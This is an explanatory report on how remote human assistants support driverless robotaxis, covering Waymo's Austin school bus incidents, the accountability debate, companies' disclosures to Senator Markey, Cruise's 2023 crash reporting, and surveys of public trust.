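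The recall covered 3,067 cars, and Waymo had updated the software on all of them by 17 November 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). Waymo said a software fault had contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a bus and then driving on. It believed the update made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the incidents continued, and the district had counted about two dozen by mid-January, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Another followed on 25 March, and the NTSB added it to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*.

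In the 12 January incident, the car stopped and then drove on, which looks the same from outside as the recalled fault. Wrong answers from remote staff could therefore have contributed to other cases too, but so far the NTSB has described an agent's role only in the January incident.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the recall worked and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified happened after the fix, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), but the agency has kept the total confidential. Most of the cases Austin had counted by January were already in the letter that NHTSA cited a week after the fix, so the agency's count probably includes later incidents or ones in other cities. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

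The NTSB was still investigating in November 2026 and had not published a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in early 2027 at the earliest.

### Why the car's check did not catch the mistake

A car can compare a remote assistant's suggested path with its own sensor data. If the two conflict, for example because the path would take the car into a cyclist, the car can reject the suggestion and stay where it is.

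In Austin, nothing blocked the Waymo's path. The danger was that a child might step into the road, expecting traffic to stay stopped, and the bus's signals warned of this. The car had sent remote staff a question about those signals. Software that could check the answer would have had little need to request it, so a car cannot reliably overrule remote staff on the questions it sends them.

When a Waymo car requests help only as an extra precaution, its software already has an answer to compare with the remote assistant's. Even when the software is uncertain, it usually rates one answer as more likely, so it can still partly check the assistant's answer.

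Suppose the software estimates a 90% chance that a bus's signals are on, and assistants are wrong 2% of the time. Out of 1,000 such buses, 900 have their signals on, and assistants wrongly answer "no" for 18 of them. The other 100 have their signals off, and assistants correctly answer "no" for 98. In total, 18 of the 116 "no" answers are wrong, or about 16%. If the software's initial estimate had been 50%, only 2% of the "no" answers would be wrong.

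A 2% risk of error may be acceptable when the question is which lane some cones close, but a 16% risk that children are boarding a bus is not, because a car that waits needlessly delays some traffic, while one that goes when it shouldn't may hit a child. The safer rule is for the car to stay put, or request a second person's answer, whenever the first answer contradicts the software's estimate and the harm could be serious. The NTSB has not reported the Waymo software's confidence before the car requested help, so it is unclear whether such a rule would have stopped this car.

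Caution can also cause problems, as when cars waiting for confirmation at dark traffic signals added to the jams during San Francisco's power cut. A strict rule to wait makes more sense for a school bus, because the bus soon drives off and the car can go.

### How help can reduce errors and add new ones

A remote assistant who sometimes makes mistakes can still make a car much safer. Suppose a car is uncertain in 100 situations and would get ten of them wrong on its own. If an assistant would get only two wrong, and the car has no effective way to reject a bad answer, asking for help reduces the errors from ten to two.

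Those two are not necessarily among the original ten. If the assistant's mistakes are independent of the car's, the 100 situations divide, on average, as follows.

| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Car alone would be right | 88.2 | 1.8 |
| Car alone would be wrong | 9.8 | 0.2 |

The assistant corrects 9.8 of the car's errors and introduces 1.8 in situations the car would have handled properly. Austin may have been an introduced error, since the car had correctly stopped, but nobody has published what it would have done without an answer.

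In practice the mistakes probably overlap more, because glare or a blocked view can mislead both the software and a person. In the extreme case, both of the assistant's errors would be among the car's ten, so the assistant would correct the other eight and add none.

The benefit also depends on when the car asks for help. If the car would be wrong 1% of the time in some type of situation and assistants are wrong 2% of the time, always obeying the assistants doubles the errors. A software update that improves the car's decisions can therefore make a useful question harmful, unless the company removes the question or lets the car give more weight to its own assessment. Waymo's cars resolve most of their questions before an assistant answers, which limits the problem.

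Counting errors also doesn't show how serious each one is. A car that is wrong on its own may stay stopped when it could have gone, while a wrong "No" from an assistant can send it forward. Two such errors by assistants could do more harm than ten by the car, so a company that tracks only its assistants' accuracy could miss the most harmful mistakes.

### Other incidents involving remote staff

According to Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, a Waymo car drove through a red light in January 2024 because a remote operator had given it an incorrect command. A moped rider who had a green light fell and slid, presumably in reaction to the car entering the junction. No injuries were reported.

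As in the Austin case, a person gave a wrong answer about a signal, and the car moved when the law required it to wait. This time, a moped rider had to react to the car. Traffic signals protect people who are not yet in the way, so a check for obstacles may find nothing wrong until it is almost too late.

Two known cases in two years do not show how often remote staff make such mistakes, because a wrong answer that leads to no crash may never become public. The Austin mistake came to light in an investigation of school buses. The bus involved, like others in the city, had cameras that record vehicles passing illegally.

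Markey asked each company to describe every crash or near-miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Motional said there were none. Aurora did not answer yes or no, and repeated that its specialists only offer advice. May Mobility treated the details as confidential and referred him to the crash reports that companies file with NHTSA. Tesla did not answer the question in its letter.

Tesla's silence matters more than the others' because its staff can drive a car directly. A remote driver's mistake goes straight to the steering or the accelerator, rather than being an answer that the ADS processes first. Tesla limits the possible harm with its 10 mph cap and its checks on the connection and the car. However, Tesla does not say in its letter whether the car would brake by itself if a remote driver steered it towards someone, or whether such a crash has ever happened.

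Remote staff also help cars recover from the software's mistakes. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). It braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped. A remote tactician then guided it as it reversed out, and first responders blocked two of the three lanes with cones. Zoox found no injuries and recalled the software on all 105 affected cars.

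The Zoox report describes no mistake by the tactician and mentions no contact with them before the car had stopped. The software may not have classified the smoke as a problem, in which case it would not have requested help. A car can also detect an emergency and act before anyone replies, as a Cruise robotaxi did in 2023 when it pulled over with a pedestrian trapped beneath it. Better remote assistants would not prevent failures like these, because they become involved too late.

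### Is advice a safety function?

Koopman argues that the 2024 red-light incident shows companies are wrong to treat remote assistants as having no role in safety. Depending on the company, an assistant's decisions may include what a police officer's gesture means, whether a shape on the road is a person, and whether a car can safely move after a crash that might have involved a pedestrian. In his view, what matters is "whether the remote operator's decision can cause harm to road users", not whether the assistant has a steering wheel.

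If people can get hurt when remote staff do their work badly, that work is a safety function. The company then needs qualified staff, sufficiently reliable equipment, and records of who answered what. Koopman worries that a company that denies the work is a safety function has little reason to pay for any of this. Even if today's operators keep high standards, competitors could undercut them by using untrained staff or, he predicts, a chatbot.

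The companies reply that the ADS performs the whole driving task and can do so safely without help. Aurora's letter cites the industry's own guidance, under which remote assistance cannot perform safety-critical functions. On this view, a bad suggestion is like bad directions from a passenger, which a competent driver ignores if they are dangerous to follow.

This reply works best for obstacles. Koopman imagines an assistant who tells a car at night that a pedestrian on a crosswalk is only a shadow. A reader of his article objected that a car fit for public roads should still detect the pedestrian and brake, whatever the assistant said. The objection is fair, and it is why companies keep collision avoidance in the car. But independent collision avoidance reduces the danger of a wrong answer without eliminating it. As Koopman had already pointed out, software faults have caused robotaxis with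 lidar to hit a city bus and a utility pole.

The companies' reply is much weaker for signals and traffic rules. In Austin, the car made an illegal manoeuvre after the agent answered, even though it was able to reject the agent's advice. The comparison with a passenger also fails, because a driver who can't tell whether a light is red and asks a passenger is relying on that passenger for safety.

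The companies also take precautions that make sense for a job in which errors can hurt people, which fits Koopman's view better than their public position. Motional trains its agents for about 60 days. May Mobility turns badly handled sessions into training simulations, counsels the assistant and dismisses people whose mistakes are serious or persistent. Tesla takes staff off duty for coaching if an audit reveals a gap in their knowledge. Aurora's safety organisation analyses any safety event that occurs during a remote session.

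Each company sets its own version of these precautions, and they vary. Aurora's specialists, for instance, work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility's assistants work less than eight hours and get ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked. Neither company has published error rates that would show whether longer shifts lead to more wrong answers.

Koopman does not expect remote assistants to be perfect. He would hold the manufacturer responsible for a wrong answer because, in his view, the car should not have accepted it. That would give companies a reason to improve both the answers and how the car checks them.

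### What Waymo's crash record shows

Waymo's crash record is the best evidence that a car and its remote staff can work safely together. Over 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. Occasional wrong answers from remote staff evidently did not cancel out that difference. The distance is still too short to tell how Waymo compares on deaths alone, because human drivers would have had only one or two fatal crashes over it.

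The data behind the figure also probably end before the mistake in Austin and before much of the fleet's later growth. According to NHTSA, Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week, so it would have reached 127 million that autumn.

A crash record also leaves out dangerous acts that happen to end well. It would not include the Austin incident, or the 2024 red-light incident if the moped rider escaped serious injury. Koopman's back-of-the-envelope estimate is that Waymo's cars broke the law around school buses perhaps ten times as often as human drivers, which contradicts the company's claim that they do better. Human drivers break this law too, as five other vehicles did when they passed the bus on East Oltorf Street. But a car can be worse than human drivers at one rare task even if it is much safer overall.

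We also can't tell from Waymo's crash record how much the remote staff contributed, because the record reflects everything Waymo does. Suppose Waymo's cars had ten serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 100. Without remote staff, the cars might have had 40, which would mean the staff prevented 30, or they might have had eight, which would mean the staff's mistakes added two. The published result would be 90% fewer crashes in both cases.

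Comparing companies would not settle the question, because their software, streets and staffing all differ. Removing remote assistance from some cars would be a cleaner test, but it would strand passengers and might endanger people.

Waymo could learn much of this from its own logs. Each time an agent answers, the company could record what the software would have done without the agent's answer, and compare that with the answer and what turned out to be true. That would show how many errors agents correct and how many they introduce. Waymo could also send a sample of requests to two agents who cannot see each other's replies. If they disagreed about whether a school bus had its signals on, the car could stay where it was.

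## What companies tell the public about the people behind the cars

Most of what the public knows about remote staff comes from the companies that employ them. These companies tell people that a person is there if needed, which reassures nervous riders, but also that the car doesn't need a person, which makes it driverless. Both can be true, since a car can do all its own driving and still get stuck without advice. But a company that stresses only one misleads people about what remote staff do.

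In 2021, Cruise was testing driverless cars in San Francisco with an employee in the front seat who could stop the car. A spokesman said that Cruise kept "humans in the loop" partly "in order to build trust with the public", according to Claims Journal's *Humans Emerge as Secret Weapon for Autonomous Vehicle Startups*. He was talking about tests with an employee aboard, not promising that someone would watch the cars from an office.

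Waymo wrote in its 2024 post about remote assistance that its software "is in control of the vehicle at all times", and ended by promising that "a helpful human is no more than a touch of a button away". Riders who press the button in the car reach the support team, not the remote assistants whom the rest of the post describes. Waymo also tells riders on its help pages that support will "reach out soon" if a ride stops unexpectedly. A rider who gets a call without asking for one might reasonably conclude that somebody had been watching.

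By 2026, Waymo was emphasising the car's independence. Mauricio Peña, the company's chief safety officer, used the phrase "fully autonomous" five times in his *Written Testimony* to the Senate (Peña, 2026). He mentioned Waymo's mechanics, technicians, dispatchers and facilities managers, but not remote assistants.

In its standard, SAE International advises against using the word "autonomous", partly because it obscures whether a vehicle depends on anyone outside it. Waymo's use of the word is defensible if it means that the car does all the driving, but a listener could easily take it to mean that the car never needs anyone's help.

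Tesla's wording is harder to defend. In its letter to Markey, Tesla wrote that it had operated "a fully autonomous rideshare service" in Austin since June 2025. But Fortune (2025) reported that the service began with safety drivers in the passenger seat, and Musk did not announce rides without them until January 2026. A senator reading the letter would not learn that these safety drivers had existed, though Tesla could reply that a Level 4 car with a safety driver aboard is still a Level 4 car, because an SAE level describes a car's design. Tesla also wrote that its remote staff "play a critical part in supporting vehicle safety", and then that its ADS can drive safely "without the need for remote assistance".

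The name of Tesla's driver-assistance product, "Full Self-Driving", adds to the confusion because the product requires a driver who watches the road constantly. In 2021 Tesla warned owners testing a new version to "be prepared to act immediately", and it has since added "Supervised" to the name. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argued that this history gives the public reason to doubt that Tesla's robotaxis are as independent as the company claims.

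Other companies have made similar claims. Sterling Anderson, a co-founder of Aurora, said in a 2024 podcast that there would be nobody in its trucks and that "We're not Wizard of Oz-ing this thing", according to The Irish Times' *Why driverless vehicles just can't quit humans*. He was talking about the cab, and Aurora soon had to put an observer back in the driver's seat. Motional told Markey that it "does not utilize Remote Assistance Operators", the term in his letter, but the people who provide what it calls "Remote Vehicle Assistance" do the work he was asking about.

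A company can mislead people with a false statement, with a true statement that creates a false impression, or by staying silent. A regulator can punish a false report, but withholding a figure may not break any rule.

### What Waymo had disclosed before 2026

Waymo had talked publicly about its remote staff for years before February 2026, when many people reacted to news of them as if the company had been hiding them. In 2021, Waymo told Reuters that it had four teams monitoring and assisting its fleet, whose work included providing a "second pair of eyes" in situations such as road closures. Nathaniel Fairfield, a Waymo engineer, said the company did not use "joysticking", or driving by remote control, because "we don't think remote humans actually add safety".

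In its 2024 post, Waymo went further, showing pictures of the assistants' screens and acknowledging that the assistants could propose a path for the car. In July 2025, it told a Financial Times columnist, whose article The Irish Times carried, that the staff worked for the IT company Cognizant in Arizona, Michigan and "an offshore location". In November 2025, it published a post about independent audits. For one of these, the certification company TÜV SÜD reviewed the remote assistance programme and visited one of its centres for several days. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the auditors checked whether the work counted as remote assistance or remote driving, and found that the company followed the AVSC's guidance. The audit is useful outside evidence, although the AVSC is an industry group.

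Zoox had also published a safety report, a post and videos about its tacticians. Aurora says it has discussed remote assistance publicly since 2019, and it briefed Markey's staff in October 2025, four months before he opened his investigation.

When the newsletter Changing Lanes concluded that "None of this is new," it was right about the existence of remote assistants and roughly what they do. But Waymo declined to tell the Financial Times how many there were, and an "offshore location" could mean almost any country. Waymo kept its staffing numbers confidential until February 2026, according to a passage from the newsletter Understanding AI quoted in Human Progress' *Waymo reveals key stat*.

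Markey's office described the remote workers as "largely unknown to the public", which may be true, since few people read robotaxi companies' blogs. Elliot Katz, co-founder of the remote-driving company Phantom Auto, told Reuters in 2021 that remote help had been the industry's "dirty little secret" a few years earlier, because companies wanted people to believe their cars could go everywhere by themselves.

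### Cruise and the October 2023 crash

The clearest case of a false statement is Cruise's, although it was about a crash and not remote staff. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

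The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what Cruise told officials, and Cruise filed the firm's report with the CPUC (Cruise, 2024). More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. In the first day or so, Cruise gave different information to different outsiders.

| Audience | What Cruise showed or told them |
|---|---|
| Reporters | A video that stopped just before the Cruise car hit the woman |
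| Mayor's office, California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and NHTSA | By Cruise's account, the full video over faulty internet connections, with no spoken mention of the dragging |
| NHTSA, in writing | A crash report that omitted the dragging, and a copy of the full video the same day |
| San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department | The full video, with a discussion of the dragging |
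| CPUC | According to Cruise employees, an offer to show the full video, which it declined |

Cruise's staff planned to let the "video speak for itself" and answer any questions that followed. Even with a good connection, this was a poor plan because it relied on officials to notice the most important fact, that the car had dragged the pedestrian, in a 45-second video with nine views. Cruise was also preoccupied with correcting early reports that its car had caused the initial collision, and it told everyone about the other driver but not about the dragging. According to Vice's *Cruise Exec Omitted Pedestrian Dragging in Summary of Self-Driving Car Incident*, a Cruise executive's email to the DMV described the car "making impact" with the pedestrian and left out the dragging.

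The DMV said it never saw the full video at the meeting and learned about the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel could not establish for certain which video Cruise had played. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars in California. Cruise then stopped its driverless cars nationwide, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November, as Fortune (2023) reported.

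Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to officials, but found that Cruise's staff had not intentionally misled regulators, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that the firm also criticised Cruise's "passive, nontransparent approach" to disclosure. Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former Cruise workers but no regulators. Bryant Walker Smith pointed out in a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that the firm's clients were Cruise and its parent company, General Motors.

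Ten months later, Cruise accepted a harsher account. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, the company admitted giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine and prosecutors deferred the case for three years, so no court tested the evidence. Cruise had also failed to correct the omission in a second report ten days after the crash, even though NHTSA already had the video.

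### Cruise's figures on remote help

Reporters began looking more closely at Cruise's remote staff after the suspension. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles and that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers for every car. According to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*, the newspaper said the workers frequently had to "do something to remotely control a car".

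Vogt, then chief executive, replied on the website Hacker News that staff assisted the cars 2–4% of the time. A spokeswoman told CNBC that a remote assistance session typically occurred every four to five miles, and that Cruise had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. She said the assistants gave directions but did not control the cars, and that the cars often signaled for help before it was clear they needed it. Cruise's staffing ratio covers only remote assistants, while the newspaper's covers all operations workers, so the two do not conflict.

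Cruise's figures are detailed enough to check against each other. At 14 mph, roughly the average speed on San Francisco's main roads, a car takes 17 to 21 minutes to drive the four to five miles between sessions. If staff were helping it for 2–4% of that time, each session lasted about 20 to 50 seconds, and an assistant with 15 to 20 cars was busy for 30% to 80% of a shift. These numbers are plausible if staff were answering questions rather than driving the cars.

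No other major robotaxi company has published as much as Cruise. Gizmodo praised Cruise's openness, but its headline said the cars "require" human help every few miles. Other companies may have learned from this that publishing a rate brings bad publicity, though none has given that as a reason for withholding theirs.

### The Senate hearing and the viral reaction

Markey sent his questions to seven companies on 3 February 2026. The next day, he questioned Peña at a Senate hearing on self-driving cars. "The Waymo phones a human friend for help," Markey said, using a comparison Waymo had made in 2024. He asked where the remote staff worked, and Peña revealed that some were in the Philippines.

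The answer went viral, and many news outlets and social media accounts took it to mean that people in the Philippines were driving the cars, according to *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral*. For example, Audacy's *Waymo confirms overseas remote drivers support robotaxis in rare situations* wrongly reported that Waymo's cars "can hand control to remote human drivers", when in fact the automated driving system (ADS) keeps driving.

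Peña had tried to make this clear. Koopman quotes him as saying that the assistants "provide guidance; they do not remotely drive the vehicles", and that their information is "just one additional input". Koopman objected that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a modern car's computer, and accused Waymo of avoiding the question of whether its assistants are drivers. The accusation goes a little too far, because Waymo did answer the question. The Blaze's *In Senate hot seat, Waymo denies overseas 'response agents' secretly operate its driverless taxis* quotes the denial "They're not remote drivers", and Waymo repeated it in writing two weeks later.

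Koopman has a stronger case against Peña's phrase "just one additional input". It accurately describes how the software works, since the car combines an assistant's answer with other information, but it can mislead people into thinking that the answer carries little weight. In Austin, three weeks before the hearing, a Waymo car had driven past a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it the wrong answer.

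Waymo's reply, published on 17 February, came from Ryan McNamara, the company's head of operations and a former US Navy fighter pilot. Markey had compared remote assistants with aircraft dispatchers, and in the public version McNamara called such comparisons "wrong". Dispatchers actively monitor a flight, plan its route around the weather and oversee mechanical matters for the whole journey, which Waymo's assistants don't do for a car.

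McNamara is right about the work, but his answer is less complete on qualifications, which the comparison also raises. Airline dispatchers in the United States do not fly the aircraft either, yet they need a federal certificate because their decisions affect its safety. Waymo, by contrast, trains and certifies its own assistants.

### Assistants in the Philippines

About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in two cities in the Philippines, through contractors. Markey's office found that none of the other six companies used remote assistants overseas. Waymo requires its assistants in the Philippines to have a valid Philippine driving licence, but not an American one. They also need a clean driving record and good English, and must take drug tests. Waymo says it also trains them on local road rules and tests them on each task.

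Markey's office argues that a foreign licence is no substitute for passing an American driving test. The argument is strongest when an answer depends on an American convention, such as what a school bus's flashing lights mean. But individual states issue American licences, and a Michigan licence doesn't show that its holder has studied Texas law. A test on the specific task could be better evidence, if someone other than Waymo could see the questions and pass rates. Motional employs a few assistants who cannot get a licence because of a physical disability, so a person can evidently judge a road scene without being licensed to drive.

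Markey also warned that overseas centres "may be more susceptible to physical takeover", according to SFist's *Some Waymo Robotaxis Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026). Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Buddy Carter, a Republican congressman, shared some of Markey's concerns and asked the Transportation Department to investigate.

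An intruder in a Philippine centre could not steer a Waymo car, because the assistants there have no tool for doing so. The intruder could perhaps send wrong answers, possibly to many cars at once. Waymo says it encrypts the link, gives each account access only to the tasks its owner is certified for, and can move work to another centre if one goes down. Waymo would need these measures in Arizona too. Moving the work overseas changes which country's police, courts and data-protection laws apply, and Markey's office has a stronger case on that point than on driving licences.

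Another complaint at the hearing was that the jobs were going abroad. The number is small, since Waymo would need about 150 full-time workers to staff its Philippine desks around the clock.

### Why companies withhold the rate of requests

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published its findings on 31 March. The first was that every company had refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. "Intervene" is slightly misleading, because it suggests a person noticing danger and stepping in. Markey had asked more precisely for the number of sessions per mile or per trip, and for the share in which a person's input changed the car's driving plan. The companies responded as follows.

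| Company | What it wrote about frequency | Reason for giving no rate |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | It "varies" | Operational details are proprietary |
| May Mobility | It is "continually changing" | Confidential, and companies' figures "aren't comparable and could be misleading" |
| Motional | The share of requests involving static obstacles, but not the total | None |
| Nuro | The ADS handles the "vast majority" of situations by itself | Security, privacy and confidentiality |
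| Tesla | Nothing: its letter skips the question | Trade secrets |
| Waymo | Requests per mile have fallen, and the ADS resolves most of them before an answer arrives | Trade secrets, and the raw number is "not material" |
| Zoox | Staff help only when the ADS asks | None |

Waymo told Markey that it keeps detailed figures on requests by city and time of day so that it can plan staffing.

Waymo mainly argues that publishing figures such as how often its cars request remote help would give competitors "deep insights" into its engineering progress and growth plans. The request rate would show roughly how much the software had improved, but not how Waymo's engineers improved it. Waymo already publishes its crash rates and mileage, which also show progress. Publishing the request rate could still do some commercial harm, because competitors could use it to better estimate Waymo's labour costs.

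Waymo applies the argument inconsistently, though. In the same letter, it says it cannot share the ratio of operators to vehicles, but gives the number of assistants on duty and the size of the fleet, so anyone can work out an overall ratio.

May Mobility's objection, that the figures are not comparable, is sounder. Suppose one company's cars send ten requests every 100 miles and resolve nine of them before anyone answers, while another's send two and need a person for both. The first fleet looks five times as dependent on people if we count requests, but the second is twice as dependent if we count answers. Waymo's cars behave more like the first fleet, so the company has good reason to dislike a raw count.

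But this is a reason to agree on a definition, and it doesn't justify publishing nothing. A company could also publish its figure and explain what it counts, as Cruise did.

Waymo's published numbers give only a rough upper limit on how often its remote assistants help its cars. Seventy assistants provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and the fleet was driving about 4 million miles a week in February 2026. That comes to at most 10.6 seconds of an assistant's time per mile. If an answer takes 30 seconds, the staff could give at most one every 2.8 miles. The true rate must be lower, since nobody is busy every second of a shift and some assistants do other work. Based on these numbers, it could be close to the rate Cruise disclosed in 2023 or a hundred times lower.

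### What a standard rate could show

A useful standard would count several things per 1,000 driverless miles:

- requests that the cars sent
- requests that a person answered before the car had resolved them
- answers that changed what the car did
- minutes that cars spent stopped while waiting for help

It would also separate requests about driving from routine ones, such as checking whether a car is clean. Otherwise, a company whose assistants check the cabin after every ride would seem to have cars that often need help with driving.

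Readers could see from these figures how much the service depends on people and whether that dependence is shrinking. A city could use them to judge how a power cut might overwhelm the staff. They would also make the term "fully autonomous" more informative, since a Level 4 car could need an answer from staff every three miles or every 3,000.

Readers would learn much less about safety from how often cars request help. *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?* argues that Cruise's rate of requests was "not about safety", which is mostly right. Frequent requests may reflect appropriate caution, and a car may be making confident mistakes if it never requests help. Readers would also need to know how often remote staff gave wrong answers.

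Publishing how often cars request help could even make them less safe if companies tried to improve the figure by having cars request it less. California has had a related problem with disengagements, in which a test car's ADS hands over to its safety driver or the driver takes over. Companies testing there must report disengagements, but they have counted them differently, and experts widely dismiss the totals as a measure of safety. Reporting how many minutes cars spend stopped would discourage some attempts to lower the number of requests, because a car that needs help and doesn't request it tends to stay where it is, but it would not reveal cars that drove on when they should have requested help.

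Regulators could collect the figures confidentially instead. Aurora offered Markey a private briefing, and Tesla suggested discussing other ways to address his concerns without disclosing protected information. Confidential reporting would answer most of the objections about competitors, and a regulator could check the definitions and compare the rates with crash reports. But riders would still have to rely on what the companies chose to tell them.

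## What surveys show about trust in driverless cars

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 71% expected to feel uncomfortable as passengers in a driverless car, answering either "not too comfortable" or "not at all comfortable" (Bishop, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, 2026). Another 16% said they would be somewhat comfortable, and 7% very or extremely comfortable.

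Researchers who asked similar questions that spring got similar answers. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, found that 25% of adults would feel at least somewhat comfortable riding alone in a driverless car, compared with 23% in Pew's survey. In *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), the consumer research company JD Power put the figure at fewer than one in four vehicle owners.

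The table compares these results with polls that asked about safety, fear, trust or willingness to try a ride. *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* (James) reports Gallup's poll, and *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (Puma, 2025) reports the one by AAA, the American motoring organisation. The others come from Marist Poll's *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025* (2025) and YouGov.

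| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 2026 | 5,119 adults | "How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car?" | 71% not too or not at all comfortable |
| Batur and Pendyala, February–March 2026 | 8,567 adults | How comfortable would you feel riding alone in an autonomous vehicle? | 25% somewhat or very comfortable |
| JD Power, April 2026 | 2,898 vehicle owners | Comfort with riding in a fully self-driving vehicle | Fewer than 25% comfortable |
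| Gallup, October 2025 | US adults | Which mix of human-driven and driverless cars would be safest? | 58% all or mostly human-driven, 19% all or mostly driverless |
| Marist, July 2025 | 1,542 adults | Likelihood of trying a driverless taxi if one were available | 56% not very or not at all likely |
| YouGov | 1,002 adults | How much would you trust a driverless taxi? | 74% not very much or not at all |
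| AAA, January 2025 | 888 drivers | Would you trust a self-driving car, be afraid to ride in it, or are you unsure? | 61% afraid, 26% unsure, 13% trust |

### What the questions measure

In AAA's survey, 13% of drivers said they trusted self-driving cars, about half the share of Pew's respondents who said they would be at least somewhat comfortable in one. The surveys' different answer options probably explain part of the gap. A quarter of AAA's drivers said they were unsure, compared with 5% of Pew's respondents, who could choose among five levels of comfort. Someone who would ride in one but feel uneasy might answer "somewhat comfortable" in Pew's survey and "unsure" in AAA's.

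In Gallup's surveys, the share of people who thought roads would be safest if all or most cars were driverless fell from 28% in 2018 to 19% in 2025, even though the share who expected driverless cars to be common within five years rose. This decline doesn't necessarily conflict with Waymo's record of 90% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, because Gallup asked about driverless cars in general, while Waymo's record covers one company's cars in places it chose. A person could accept that record and still doubt that other companies' cars would do as well.

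Trust also depends on what people would use the car for. In JD Power's survey, 54% had high trust in a self-driving vehicle to pick up food, but only 31% had high trust in one to transport children. InsideEVs reports a 2026 survey in which about 30% of parents in Waymo's service areas said they would let their children under 18 ride in a robotaxi.

Riders can apparently trust driverless cars and still want public control over them. Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, reports that Texans support self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies. Three-quarters of Batur and Pendyala's respondents thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transportation, and people who had ridden in a driverless car were as likely to think so as people who had not.

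Some objections to driverless cars are about their economic effects rather than how well they drive. A University of California San Diego survey of 4,631 adults found that about 85% expected driverless cars to eliminate jobs and nearly half thought they could widen the income gap, according to HealthDay (2026). The researchers collected their data in late 2021, before most of today's robotaxi services opened.

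Many people are also unsure what a driverless car is. Only 58% of JD Power's respondents correctly identified full automation, up from 43% in 2024. Carey reports in *Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists as Industry Faces an Uncertain Future* that four in ten drivers in AAA's 2024 survey either believed they could buy a car that drives itself while they sleep or weren't sure. Nobody sold such a car. Some of these drivers may have been thinking of driver-assistance systems like Tesla's.

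### Did crashes change AAA's results?

AAA has run its survey since 2016 but changed its method in 2021, so only results from 2021 onwards are comparable, according to AutoVision News' *AVs Fail To Gain Consumer Trust*. The table shows the share of drivers who were afraid to ride in a self-driving car.

| AAA survey | Afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| Spring 2018 | 73% |
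| 2019 | 71% |
| *Change of method in 2021* | |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| January 2024 | 66% |
| January 2025 | 61% |

The crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018 may have made people more afraid of driverless cars. Two months later, AAA's survey put the share who were afraid at 73%, according to Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018). The figure was still 71% in 2019, which AAA attributed to several "high-profile" crashes, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. But it had already fallen 15 points during 2017, to 63% from the 78% reported in Gajanan's *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds* (2017). Because the figure had recently changed by more than ten points, the ten-point rise after the crash is weak evidence that the crash caused it.

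The largest rise in fear since the change of method came before the best-known robotaxi crash. *Fear of Self-Driving Cars on the Rise* (Puma, 2023) reports that the share of respondents who were afraid rose from 55% in the 2022 survey to 68% in the 2023 survey. Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco later, in October 2023. Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive engineering research, linked the rise to crashes caused by "over-reliance on current vehicle technologies". He seems to have meant crashes of Level 2 cars, which a human driver is supposed to supervise. If he was right, drivers' failures to supervise those cars made people more afraid of cars that have no driver.

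Three months after the Cruise crash, 66% of survey respondents were afraid of driverless cars, slightly fewer than the year before. The crash may have changed few minds, or mostly alarmed people who were already afraid.

Trust rose from 9% to 13% in January 2025, which InsideEVs described as a slight improvement, and fear fell from 66% to 61%. The 2024 and 2025 surveys each had a margin of error of just over four percentage points, so the fall in fear could be due to chance.

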